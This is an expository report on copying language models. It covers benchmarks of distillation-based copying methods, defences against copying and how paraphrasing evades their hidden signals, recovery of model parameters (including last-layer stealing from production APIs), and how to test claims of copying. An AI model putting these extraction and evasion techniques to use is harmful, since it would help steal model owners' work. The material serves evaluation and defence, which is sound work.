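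| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 questions the target gets right | 68 | 52 |
| Right on the 20 questions the target gets wrong | 2 | 18 |
| Total score | 70 | 70 |
| Both copy and target wrong | 18 | 2 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 12 | 0 |

Copy A succeeds and fails on largely the same questions as the target. Copy B has different strengths, and could be the more useful addition for a customer who already uses the target. Error consistency would reveal this difference, but not the 12 shared mistakes.

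When two models both get a four-option question wrong, they will match a third of the time if they pick among the wrong options at random, and more often if one wrong option is tempting. A shared wrong number in open-ended arithmetic is less likely to be a coincidence. Unrelated language models also share errors, so the tester needs to count the same kind of matches for an unrelated control model.

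Results on individual problems are noisier than total scores. Xu and colleagues gave an unchanged Qwen3-8B the same 200 maths problems twice at temperature 0. On the second run, it gained six correct answers and lost nine. Most such changes came from the server processing many requests together. In another trial, sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changes from 16 to 4. Judging each problem by the share of correct answers out of 128 left only one change in the original comparison.

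A model's average accuracy can also rise while it gets worse at some problems. Training Qwen3-8B on its own correct solutions raised its average accuracy by 5.6 points on 1,163 problems chosen because it had solved them some of the time. But 106 problems that it had solved at least half the time before training were solved less than half the time afterward, compared with about 8 for an unchanged model.

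### Six copying methods compared

The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues compares six methods of copying a language model under matched conditions. In the main experiment, each method had 1,000 queries to copy Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, starting from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

- **SeqKD** trains the copy on the target's full answers.
- **Model Leeching** puts the queries into templates and trains only on the answer text it extracts from the replies.
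- **QEDKS** begins with three questions and generates the rest from templates and the target's replies.
- **LoRD** trains on the target's answers together with candidate answers from the copy.
- **SODA** takes the finished SeqKD copy and trains it to prefer the target's answers to its own.
- **GAD** trains the copy alongside a second model that learns to tell its answers from the target's.

The benchmark's accuracy score is the unweighted average of scores on six tasks: school science (ARC-Challenge), choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag), exam questions (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), resolving ambiguous references (WinoGrande) and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K). The 817 TruthfulQA questions together therefore count as much as the 14,042 from MMLU. Similarity is the average rescaled BERTScore between the copy's and the target's responses to 3,000 prompts outside the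 training data. Repetition, or Rep-4, is the share of four-token sequences in a response that repeat an earlier one.

| Method | Six-task average | MMLU | GSM8K | BERTScore | Rep-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 61.1% | 58.6% | 84.8% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.1% | 63.4% | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | 57.4% | 46.4% | 84.5% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | 61.1% | 58.5% | 85.1% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
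| GAD | 55.8% | 35.1% | 86.1% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | 59.1% | 58.5% | 84.1% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

SeqKD and Model Leeching tie on average accuracy, but one is 7 points better at arithmetic and the other is nearly 5 points better on exam questions. Their BERTScores, compared earlier, probably differ so much because Model Leeching keeps the target's answer but not its wording. GAD's copy has the best arithmetic score but the worst average accuracy, and it constantly repeats itself. QEDKS's copy comes closest to the target's wording but is not the most accurate.

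Liu and colleagues don't report the starting model's or the target's scores on the six tasks, so readers can't calculate gap closed from their results. They also don't include a matched-training control. Most of the copies' 61% may come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Their tests with different query budgets support the same conclusion. After 100 queries, four of the methods had accuracies of 60% to 62%, BERTScores of 0.34 to 0.35 and almost identical repetition. SeqKD processed its training examples in groups of at least 32, so 100 queries allowed at most four updates to the model. The most likely explanation is that all four copies were still close to the starting model. A BERTScore of about 0.34 would then be the floor for this pair of models, and the extra 900 queries did not increase SeqKD's similarity.

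More queries sometimes made results worse. With 10,000 queries, SeqKD's accuracy was still 60.5%, but its BERTScore fell to 0.139 and its repetition rose to 0.464. Model Leeching's accuracy fell to 56.3%.

Small differences between the methods may not mean much. SeqKD scored 61.1% in the main comparison but 58.3% as the baseline for another experiment with the same models and number of queries. This 2.8-point gap is larger than the two points separating the best four methods.

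### Ten defences and two ways round them

In the tests of defences, the target was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the starting model was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions. The ten defences have four different aims, so Liu and colleagues score each kind separately.

| Aim | Defences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise copying from the queries | MMD, PRADA, SEAT | MMD and SEAT flagged every batch of QEDKS queries, but none of the three flagged more than 5% of SeqKD's |
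| Make the answers less useful for training | ADS, DOGe, Trace Rewriting | the largest loss of accuracy was 3.5 points (ADS against QEDKS), and some copies improved |
| Leave a detectable signal in the copy | ADFP, GINSEW, Radioactivity | no consistent difference between copies trained on marked and unmarked answers |
| Recognise a copy by its answers | DuFFin | most copies scored below most models that had never queried the target |

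DuFFin shows how item-level agreement can mislead. It measures how often a model gives the target's answer to 508 multiple-choice questions. The SeqKD copy agreed on 25% of them, slightly less than its starting model (28%). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no part in the copying, agreed on 71%. It isn't an independent control because it belongs to the target's family, but a Mistral model from another company also agreed more often than the copy, on 36%.

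The benchmark also tests whether a copy-maker can remove hidden signals by rewriting the target's answers before training. Paraphrasing the answers lowered the copy's accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 points and its BERTScore from 0.33–0.38 to 0.14–0.17. Translating them into French and back lowered accuracy to about 50% and the BERTScore to below 0.09. These tests can't show that rewriting defeats the defences, because the original signals had barely registered in the copies, but paraphrasing can make a copy sound much less like its target with little loss of ability.

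Similarity and ability do not always increase together in ordinary distillation either. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that language models that agreed more with their teachers did not always score better, especially on complex reasoning. In one of two experiments on image classifiers by Stanton and colleagues, extra training images raised a student's agreement with its teacher but lowered its accuracy.

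### Tasks that take many steps

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's order system. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, provides the tools, passes their results back to the model and controls when the agent stops. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Suppose Opus 4.5 is the target, and in the standard scaffold a starting model scores 30% and the copy made from it scores 42%. The copy has closed 75% of the gap between the starting model and the target if the tester uses the target's score from the standard scaffold, but only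 47% with its score from Claude Code.

Evidence is mixed on how much the scaffold affects scores. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares public results on SWE-bench, an older set of programming tasks, and finds that the same model's scores typically spanned 15.6 points across scaffolds. Different teams submitted those results, so some of the spread may reflect differences in their effort. In a controlled test of three models in three scaffolds, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes only 0.3% of the variation in success to the scaffold, compared with 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. One model still scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

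Scaffolds can also change which tasks a model solves without changing how many it solves, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). Rankings of the same models were similar across scaffolds on some benchmarks but hardly matched on others. The tester should therefore run all the models, including the matched-training control, in the same scaffold, and preferably repeat the test in several. Repeated runs also matter because scores vary by chance. In a test on 15 customer-service tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 27 points, but chance variation between single runs could be about 13 points.

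An agent's steps give more to compare than its final result, but many are unavoidable. Every agent that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool. Yang and colleagues therefore count only optional tools, meaning those that some successful models used for a task and others didn't. Including unavoidable tools raised the agreement between unrelated models by 12 points on average.

The researchers combined this measure with two others, for the order of an agent's steps and its reuse of earlier results, and tested the combination on a Qwen model they had trained on 200 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's task records. After training, the Qwen model's combined similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72. Its similarity to DeepSeek R1, whose records were not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. On a standard comparison of the whole sequence of steps, similarity to Claude and to R1 rose by about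 the same amount, so that comparison would not have identified the teacher. Agreement with Claude on optional tools rose only from 0.55 to 0.60. Most of the increase in combined similarity to Claude came from the reuse of earlier results, which also became more like R1's.

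## Showing that original parameters were recovered

All the measures so far compare what two models do. A claim that someone recovered a model's original parameters is stronger, because a copy can give the same answers as its target with quite different parameters. Testing this claim requires access to the original parameters and a rule for when two sets of parameters count as the same.

### One function, many sets of parameters

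Many neural networks use a non-linear function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Here is a network with one input, x, and one neuron:

2·ReLU(3x + 1)

The neuron's incoming weight is 3, its bias is 1 and its outgoing weight is 2. Dividing the incoming weight and the bias by 3, and multiplying the outgoing weight by 3, gives

6·ReLU(x + 1/3)

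Both networks output 0 at x = −1, 2 at x = 0 and 8 at x = 1, and they match at every other input, so no query can show which of them a provider is running. Any positive number would work in place of 3, so a single neuron has infinitely many equivalent settings. A change that alters the parameters but not the outputs is called a *symmetry*.

A negative number would not work, because dividing by −3 turns the neuron into ReLU(−x − 1/3), which is active on the opposite side of x = −1/3. The sign of a neuron's incoming weights therefore affects what it computes, and someone who has recovered those weights except for their sign still has to find the sign.

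Jagielski and colleagues give two more reasons why outputs can't identify a single set of parameters. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so a layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion equivalent orderings. A network can also contain inactive neurons. If every input lies between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 5) always outputs zero, so its outgoing weight could be any number.

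The less an interface returns, the more changes it hides.

| What the target returns | Changes that nobody can detect |
|---|---|
| Logits | rescaling neurons, reordering them, changing the outgoing weights of inactive ones |
| Scores for all classes | the above, plus adding the same amount to every logit, even an amount that depends on the input |
| Labels only | the above, plus multiplying all logits by the same positive number |

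Suppose a classifier's last layer receives a number h and computes logits of 2h + 1 for "cat" and h for "dog". Subtracting h from both and multiplying by 3 gives 3h + 3 and 0. A classifier with these new logits has different output weights but always chooses the same label as the original. A copy-maker who saw only labels therefore can't claim to have recovered the original output weights, however well the copy performs.

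### What counts as recovery

Since exact recovery is impossible, the usual standard is recovery *up to symmetry*. A network counts as recovered if rescaling and reordering the neurons can turn the recovered parameters into the target's. By this standard, 6·ReLU(x + 1/3) is a full recovery of 2·ReLU(3x + 1). Anyone claiming recovery has to list the permitted changes, because permitting more changes makes the standard easier to meet.

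Recovered numbers are never perfectly precise, so researchers also use an approximate form of functional equivalence with two tolerances, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). A copy g is (ε, δ)-equivalent to a target f on a set of inputs S if

Pr[ |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, with x drawn from S

For a classifier, the difference between two outputs is the largest difference between corresponding logits. Suppose someone recovers the example network as 6·ReLU(x + 0.333). The copy's output differs from the original's by at most 0.002 at any input, so it meets the definition with ε = 0.002 and δ = 0. If the copy also lacked a neuron that affects one input in a thousand, δ would have to be 0.001.

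A value of ε means little unless we know the scale of the outputs. An error of 0.002 is small for logits around 10 but large for logits around 0.001. The set S matters just as much, and estimating δ from a sample has the same limits as estimating agreement. The definition also concerns only outputs, so a copy can satisfy it even if its parameters are nothing like the target's.

### Why both sets of weights may not be enough

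Testing whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who has both files. Jagielski and colleagues prove this by turning a well-known hard problem into a pair of networks.

The puzzle is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Take the list 3, 5, 9, 14 and call the total T. Each input to the networks consists of four zeros and ones that choose which numbers to include, and s is the sum of the chosen numbers. The first network always outputs 0. The second computes

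ReLU(s − T + ½) + ReLU(s − T − ½) − 2·ReLU(s − T)

For whole numbers, this is ½ when s equals T and 0 otherwise. If T is 19, the networks differ on one of the 16 possible inputs, the one that selects 5 and 14. If T is 18, no choice of numbers adds up to T, so the networks are equivalent. Deciding whether the networks are equivalent therefore solves the puzzle. With 100 numbers, there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs.

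The result concerns the worst case, and a tester can often do better. If rescaling and reordering one network's neurons reproduces the other's parameters exactly, the two networks compute the same function, and the tester doesn't need to search over inputs. Failing to find such a match doesn't show that the functions differ, because networks with different numbers of neurons can compute the same function.

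Some networks are also impractical to recover. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks that output zero everywhere except in one small region, which a copy-maker can find only by trying regions one at a time. For images with 256 brightness levels, this search takes about 10²⁴ queries with just 30 neurons in a layer. Any claim of an efficient method must therefore rest on assumptions that exclude such networks.

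### Measuring error after alignment

Before comparing two sets of parameters, a tester has to remove the differences that symmetries allow, a step called *alignment*. The tester matches each recovered neuron with one of the target's and rescales it. The tester then calculates the remaining error, usually as a root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared difference.

In the example network, the true incoming weight and bias are 3 and 1. Suppose the recovered values are 1.02 and 0.33. Comparing them directly gives an RMS error of 1.48, which looks like a failure. Multiplying both by 2.95, the factor that fits best, gives 3.01 and 0.97, and the error falls to 0.02.

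Alignment can also hide a failure. If the tester allows negative factors, recovered values of −1 and −1/3 will look like a perfect match, even though the recovered neuron is active on the wrong side. The tester should either allow only positive factors or report the share of correct signs separately.

A more flexible alignment can make even random guesses appear accurate. Some comparisons allow any linear change of basis, so each column of the aligned matrix can mix all the recovered columns. If the matrices are square, this can turn almost any random matrix into the target exactly, so an error of zero would be no evidence that the parameters were recovered.

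Matching neurons creates a milder version of the same problem. In a layer with eight inputs and eight neurons, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with its closest match, ignoring sign. With 256 inputs and 256 neurons, the similarity is about 0.2. A tester should therefore align a random network in the same way and report its error too.

Small errors after alignment limit how much the outputs can differ. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, shows how to use the errors in each layer to calculate an upper bound, V, on the difference between the two models' logits. If the target's highest logit exceeds the next highest by more than 2V, the copy must give the same label. But the bound can grow with every layer and may become too large to be useful.

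### The last layer of a language model

The best-known recovery from a commercial model covers only its last layer. This layer multiplies a list of numbers, called the hidden state, by a matrix to produce one logit for every token in the vocabulary. In LLaMA 7B, Meta's public model, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The 32,000 logits can therefore vary in only 4,096 independent ways, and anyone who sees enough sets of logits can work out that number.

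In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact to recover the matrix and the length of the hidden state, or *width*. They recovered the matrix only up to a linear change of basis, because the logits would be identical if an earlier part of the model mixed the hidden numbers in some reversible way and the last layer undid the mixing.

They first tested the method on six public models, where they could check the recovered weights against the true ones. After finding the best change of basis, they calculated the RMS error between the two. For comparison, they report an error of 0.02 for a randomly initialised model.

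| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error after alignment | Random error divided by this error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 | 50 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 | 33 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 | 667 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 | 500 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 | 250 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 | 400 |

Carlini and colleagues say the random error is 100 to 500 times higher, but their own figures give a range of about 33 to 670. They also don't say whether they aligned the random model before measuring its error. Alignment probably matters little here, because the matrices are much taller than they are wide. For LLaMA 7B, the best change of basis could account for only about 13% of the real matrix's squared entries. If the random weights were about as large as the real ones, aligning them would lower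 the baseline error by roughly a third, and the difference would still be very large.

The result for GPT-2 Small is 11 below the specified 768 dimensions because of how the model behaves, not because of a measurement error. Carlini and colleagues examined its hidden states over 10,000 queries and found only 757 independent directions. At higher numerical precision all 768 appeared, although about a dozen were extremely weak. Outputs show how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which may be fewer than its specification lists.

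### OpenAI's part in the check

The researchers then tested five of OpenAI's commercial models, with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five recovered widths were correct. The paper reports widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, but omits those of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request.

The researchers also recovered the whole last layer of ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 in queries, with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 after alignment. This stronger result covers only those two models. According to the text, whole-layer recovery worked for all five, but according to a note to the results, the researchers didn't attempt it on the other three, to protect the weights.

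Outsiders can't repeat this check, because OpenAI has never released the weights of ada or babbage. They have to take the word of the company and the researchers, one of whom worked at OpenAI. Still, OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate how much of its models other people could recover. Anyone with the model files can repeat the tests on public models, which support the same conclusion.

The recovery left most of each model unknown. In LLaMA 7B, for example, the last layer has about 131 million parameters, roughly 2% of the total. Even within that layer, the unknown change of basis involves nearly 17 million numbers. Carlini and colleagues recovered none of the earlier layers, which do most of the text processing, so nobody could run a copy of ada from what they obtained. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to those layers.

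Providers often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, which might make it possible to remove the remaining ambiguity. Only one of the infinitely many equivalent matrices would fit the permitted values, though finding it is NP-hard in general.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers disclosed the method, which relied on customers being able to adjust the logits of chosen tokens and see the resulting probabilities. OpenAI stopped those adjustments from affecting the probabilities it reported. A claim that parameters were recovered should therefore give the date of the queries and the options available at the time, since a later attempt may fail even if the original result was correct.

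A provider could also disguise a model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding dimensions filled with noise, without materially changing its predictions. A measurement of width can therefore look clean and still be wrong, and only someone with the true model can rule this out.

### Beneath the last layer

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that the lack of a technique only partly explains why parameters in earlier layers are hard to recover. The argument uses small artificial models whose parameters are all known.

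Most language models adjust the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. This can narrow the ambiguity from any linear change of basis to a rotation or reflection. With a width of 64, the number of undetermined values falls from 4,096 to 2,016. Khilar recovered a last layer of this width with an RMS error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is as precise as the computer's arithmetic allows. More queries could not determine the rotation, because every rotation produces the same outputs.

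The layer beneath was much less recoverable. In one model, its inputs varied in only 8 of 64 directions, so the weights for the other 56 had no effect. Khilar could change 1,792 of the first matrix's 2,048 degrees of freedom, or 87.5%, without altering the outputs. Adding two identical neurons with opposite outgoing weights also left the outputs unchanged, because their contributions cancelled. No query could therefore reveal that the layer now had 34 neurons instead of 32.

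The 87.5% figure follows from Khilar's choice of 8 directions out of 64, so it isn't an estimate for commercial models. But the example shows that a copy-maker can't recover parameters that the inputs never exercise, so anyone claiming recovery should state which parameters the outputs could determine.

### How far small networks have been recovered

Recovering every layer has worked on much smaller networks. Jagielski and colleagues recovered classifiers with a single hidden layer from the target's logits, given as 64-bit numbers. They assumed that the network used ReLU and had fewer hidden neurons than inputs. For networks with 12,500 to 50,000 parameters, the copies gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. At 100,000 parameters, the copy and the target disagreed on two images. The recovered first-layer weights were accurate to 23 bits on average,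 or about one part in eight million.

In larger networks, about one weight estimate in 10,000 was badly wrong. Each such error also made the bias of the affected neuron wrong, which affected every calculation that used that bias. One copy of a 128-neuron network agreed with its target on only 80% of inputs. The researchers kept the recovered first-layer weights fixed and trained the remaining parameters on the target's outputs, which raised agreement to 99.75%. Training had compensated for the faulty values, so the higher agreement did not show that those values were now correct.

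According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended parameter recovery in 2020 to ReLU networks with any number of hidden layers. Their method recovers one layer at a time and requires the target's raw outputs, the number of layers and the width of each. Small errors in an early layer can grow in later ones, so numerical precision is very important.

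Later researchers relaxed some of these requirements. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) and by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2025) that uses only labels, and a paper by Qi and colleagues (2026) that covers non-linear functions other than ReLU. *Navigating the Deep* studies how to recover deep networks from numerical outputs.

Shen and colleagues remove the assumption that the architecture is known. They guess the width of a layer and check for signs that it is wrong. If the guessed width is too large by three, for instance, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. They report complete recoveries of a range of ReLU networks, but their method still requires the target's raw outputs.

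| Work | Networks | Known in advance | Outputs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU | that the network has this form | 64-bit logits |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | any number of hidden layers, ReLU | number of layers and their widths | raw outputs |
| Chen, Dong and colleagues; Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues | deep networks | architecture | labels |
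| Shen and colleagues | any number of hidden layers, ReLU | number of inputs and outputs | raw outputs |

All the networks in these experiments are very different from commercial language models. In their paper on the last layer, Carlini and colleagues list obstacles to using the methods on language models. These models take tokens as input, so a copy-maker can't make the tiny input changes that the methods depend on. They also contain components that the methods can't handle, are orders of magnitude larger than the networks tested, and return outputs of limited precision.

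### High agreement with the wrong signs

The draft by Biswas and colleagues shows that a copy can agree almost perfectly with its target even when much of the parameter recovery has failed. They aimed to recover networks from labels alone, knowing only the architecture. Each target had four hidden layers and 32 to 832 hidden neurons in total. Six of the eight targets classified artificial clusters of points, and the other two classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Half used ReLU and half used Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor (here 0.01) instead of replacing them with zero.

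The method first estimates the direction of each neuron's incoming weights, then its sign. It estimates the biases and trains the remaining parameters on the target's labels. The researchers disclose that their program also read information that a customer would never have:

- the target's lead for its top label over the runner-up
- exact gradients, which show how the logits respond to tiny changes in the input
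- the outputs of hidden neurons
- the true weights of earlier layers, when recovering later ones
- the true weights of the neuron being recovered, to correct its scale and check the result
- the true weights and biases again, when estimating signs

They therefore call their experiments "assisted". On the 256-neuron ReLU network, the program accepted 142 directions with this help, but only 24 when the researchers withheld the first item on the list. The check against true weights also makes the counts hard to interpret. For Leaky ReLU networks, the program kept a candidate if it was close enough to the real neuron, so the number of directions it "recovered" depends partly on access to the true weights.

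The table shows results from the main set of runs. The control is a distilled model, trained on the target's labels without recovering any directions. The last two columns show agreement on unusual inputs, half of them uniformly random and half spread much more widely than the ordinary data.

| Target | Accepted directions | Correct signs | Agreement: copy | Agreement: control | Unusual inputs: copy | Unusual inputs: control |
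|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, ReLU | 20 of 32 | 60% | 99.3% | 96.1% | 22% | 33% |
| Clusters, Leaky ReLU | 25 of 32 | 77% | 100% | 98.6% | 59% | 38% |
| Clusters, ReLU | 29 of 56 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 53% |
| Clusters, Leaky ReLU | 35 of 56 | 46% | 100% | 100% | 61% | 51% |
| Clusters, ReLU | 139 of 256 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 43% | 33% |
| Clusters, Leaky ReLU | 226 of 256 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 28% | 37% |
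| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 499 of 832 | 53% | 56.4% | 50.3% | 34% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, Leaky ReLU | 807 of 832 | 54% | 58.3% | 52.9% | 34% | 22% |

(The sign figures are averages over the layers in which the program accepted any directions.)

On the 256-neuron Leaky ReLU network, the copy matched every label in the ordinary test, although its signs were no more accurate than random guesses. It matched only 28% of labels on unusual inputs, so it was far from functionally equivalent. The control also scored 100% on the ordinary test without recovering any directions, so that score was not evidence of recovery. In the last row, the program accepted 97% of the directions, but the copy agreed with its target on only 58.3% of photographs.

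In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the 256-neuron ReLU network in stages, which showed where the high agreement came from. Agreement was 3% with the recovered directions alone and 14% after they estimated the biases. It rose to 100% when they trained the output layer on the target's labels, even though the program had not yet searched for better neuron signs. A neuron with the wrong sign still switches on or off at the same boundary, so a trained output layer can often separate easy clusters.

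Biswas and colleagues had also used the ordinary test inputs in the table to decide when to stop training, so they ran a cleaner experiment with the two 32-neuron networks. They repeated the process 40 times and tested the copies on 5,000 inputs they had not used for fitting or selection. When they used separate data for fitting and for choosing signs, agreement ranged from 98.90% to 99.92%. These runs still used the target's true weights to estimate signs.

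They removed that access in a separate set of 24 runs covering all six cluster networks. The share of correct signs fell from 69% to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, but average agreement after training was still 99.66%. Even these runs started from directions that the assisted program had found. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments do not show that anyone can recover such networks from labels alone.

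They also decline to rely on a combined score that their software calculates. The software gives the distilled control zero for structural similarity because it has no recovery records for that model. Nobody had aligned the control's weights with the target's to measure their similarity, so the zero was a scoring choice that favoured the recovered copy.

### What a proof has to include

If the copy's answers differ from the target's by more than rounding error, the claimant hasn't fully recovered the parameters. Matching answers don't prove full recovery, so the claimant has to submit the recovered parameters, preferably before anyone compares them with the true ones, so that the claimant can't adjust them afterwards.

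The tester then aligns the parameters, using only the changes that the claim permits, and reports the error for each layer. The report must also state how many neurons are missing. If someone recovers 139 of 256 neurons almost perfectly, an average error over those 139 leaves out the other 117. The tester must also report errors for signs, biases and output weights separately, because a correct direction doesn't determine any of them.

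Two control networks should go through the same alignment as the recovered parameters. A random network shows how much similarity the alignment creates by itself. A distilled network with the same architecture, trained on the same answers, shows how much similarity comes from learning the same task. If the distilled network's parameters are nearly as close to the target's as the recovered ones are, the recovery method has added little beyond distillation.

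The claimant also has to declare every kind of access to the target, including hidden activations, gradients and any comparison with the true weights during the recovery. This is especially important when researchers test a method on networks they trained themselves, because the true weights are on the same computer. Biswas and colleagues checked the version of their sign step that wasn't supposed to read the target's weights by replacing the target's files. The results did not change, which is good evidence that this step did not read the weights. The same check could cover a whole recovery if the program received the target's outputs from a separate machine.

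Finally, the comparison has to be made by someone who has the true weights. Anyone can do this for a public model. For a commercial model, it is usually the owner, who may have a stake in the result and may not want to reveal the weights to the claimant. An independent examiner could receive both sets of parameters in confidence and publish only the errors, the controls and the version of the target. Without access to the true weights, the claimant can show that a copy behaves like the target, but not that it has the original parameters.

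## From similarity to evidence of copying

In most of the experiments so far, researchers built the copy themselves and then measured how closely it matched the target. In a theft dispute, however, nobody outside the accused company knows why the two models resemble each other. A similarity score can measure how good a known copy is, but it can mislead when used to judge whether a model is a copy at all.

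In the October 2026 benchmark of copying methods, for example, a Mistral model that had no part in the copying matched the Qwen target's multiple-choice answers more often than a real copy did. Anyone using this score to find the copy would have accused the wrong model.

### The argument premise by premise

The argument from similarity to copying needs four premises:

1. The suspect model resembles the target by a stated amount, on stated inputs.
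2. Models built without the target's answers rarely resemble it that much.
3. Models built from the target's answers often do.
4. Copying was plausible before anyone compared the models, because the suspect's developer could query the target and the dates fit.

A tester can establish the first premise by measuring. The second is the hardest to establish, because many kinds of model count as "built without the target's answers". A floor measured with one control shows how closely a model like that control resembles the target, but a model built without the target's answers and connected to it in some other way could resemble it much more closely. The third premise can also fail, as it did for the Qwen copy. If copies seldom score highly on a measure, a high score is weaker evidence of copying.

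Even if all four premises hold, similarity is symmetrical, so it can't show which model learned from the other. Release dates usually can. Similarity also can't show whether the target's owner gave permission.

### Other reasons for a match

An honest model can resemble the target for several reasons, and each needs its own control.

| Explanation | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data | both models learned a wrong date from the same web page | a model trained on the same public data |
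| Common ancestor | two companies fine-tuned the same public model | the public model, and other models made from it |
| Public text written by the target | a developer's web crawl included chatbot conversations that users had posted | a model trained on a similar crawl by a developer who didn't query the target |
| Convergence | two good models give the same right answers and fall for the same trick questions | several unrelated models as accurate as the suspect |
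| Relayed requests | the suspect's interface passes questions on to the target | the suspect's own weights, run on the tester's computer |

Public text is the most awkward of these explanations because a model trained on posted conversations with the target has learned from the target's outputs, even if its developer never sent the target a query. If a suspect model names the target's developer when asked who made it, it could have learned that answer from a few thousand web pages. Shared mistakes on questions that nobody is likely to have posted online would be better evidence of copying.

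A developer can also buy the target's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime bought conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, from data vendors and trained on them. The resulting models could be equally similar to the target whether a developer queries it, buys transcripts or scrapes them from the web.

Anthropic alleges that two companies relayed customer requests to Claude. It says that in one ten-day period, Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 requests and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. It says DeepSeek did the same for selected users of certain coding tools. If so, a tester who compared "Kimi" with Claude through Moonshot's interface could have found near-perfect agreement, even if Kimi itself had learned nothing from Claude. With DeepSeek, the result could have depended on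 which coding tool the tester used.

### How often language models share errors

Convergence is the best-measured explanation. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option exam questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

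| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | If models picked wrong answers at random | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% | 100% |

The random rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. The averages cover all pairs, including models from the same family, so they overstate how often unrelated models agree. One related pair, a Llama model that reads images and an earlier text-only Llama, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

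Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of a pair of models is related to how often they make the same mistake. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong. The estimate rose to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. On Hugging Face, sharing a company or a base architecture each added about seven points, and high accuracy in both models added about five.

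If the target is highly accurate, the tester therefore needs control models that are also highly accurate. Suppose a suspect gives the same wrong answer as the target on 70% of the Helm questions that both get wrong. That is ten percentage points above the average pair, but slightly below what the regression predicts for two highly accurate models from different companies.

The researchers found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. They measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and a person's, and these errors were strongly correlated across models. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an eccentric one makes every model appear wrong in the same direction.

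One pair of models is hard to explain by convergence. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of these, differing on only about four. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. One company may have built on the other's model, both may have used the same third model, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers twice. The match is strong evidence of some connection, but it doesn't show what the connection is.

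The share of joint errors on which two models agree does not measure how often they fail on the same questions. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that covers both. Kim and colleagues describe it as adjusting for the models' accuracy, as error consistency does, but also counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options, not just its final choice.

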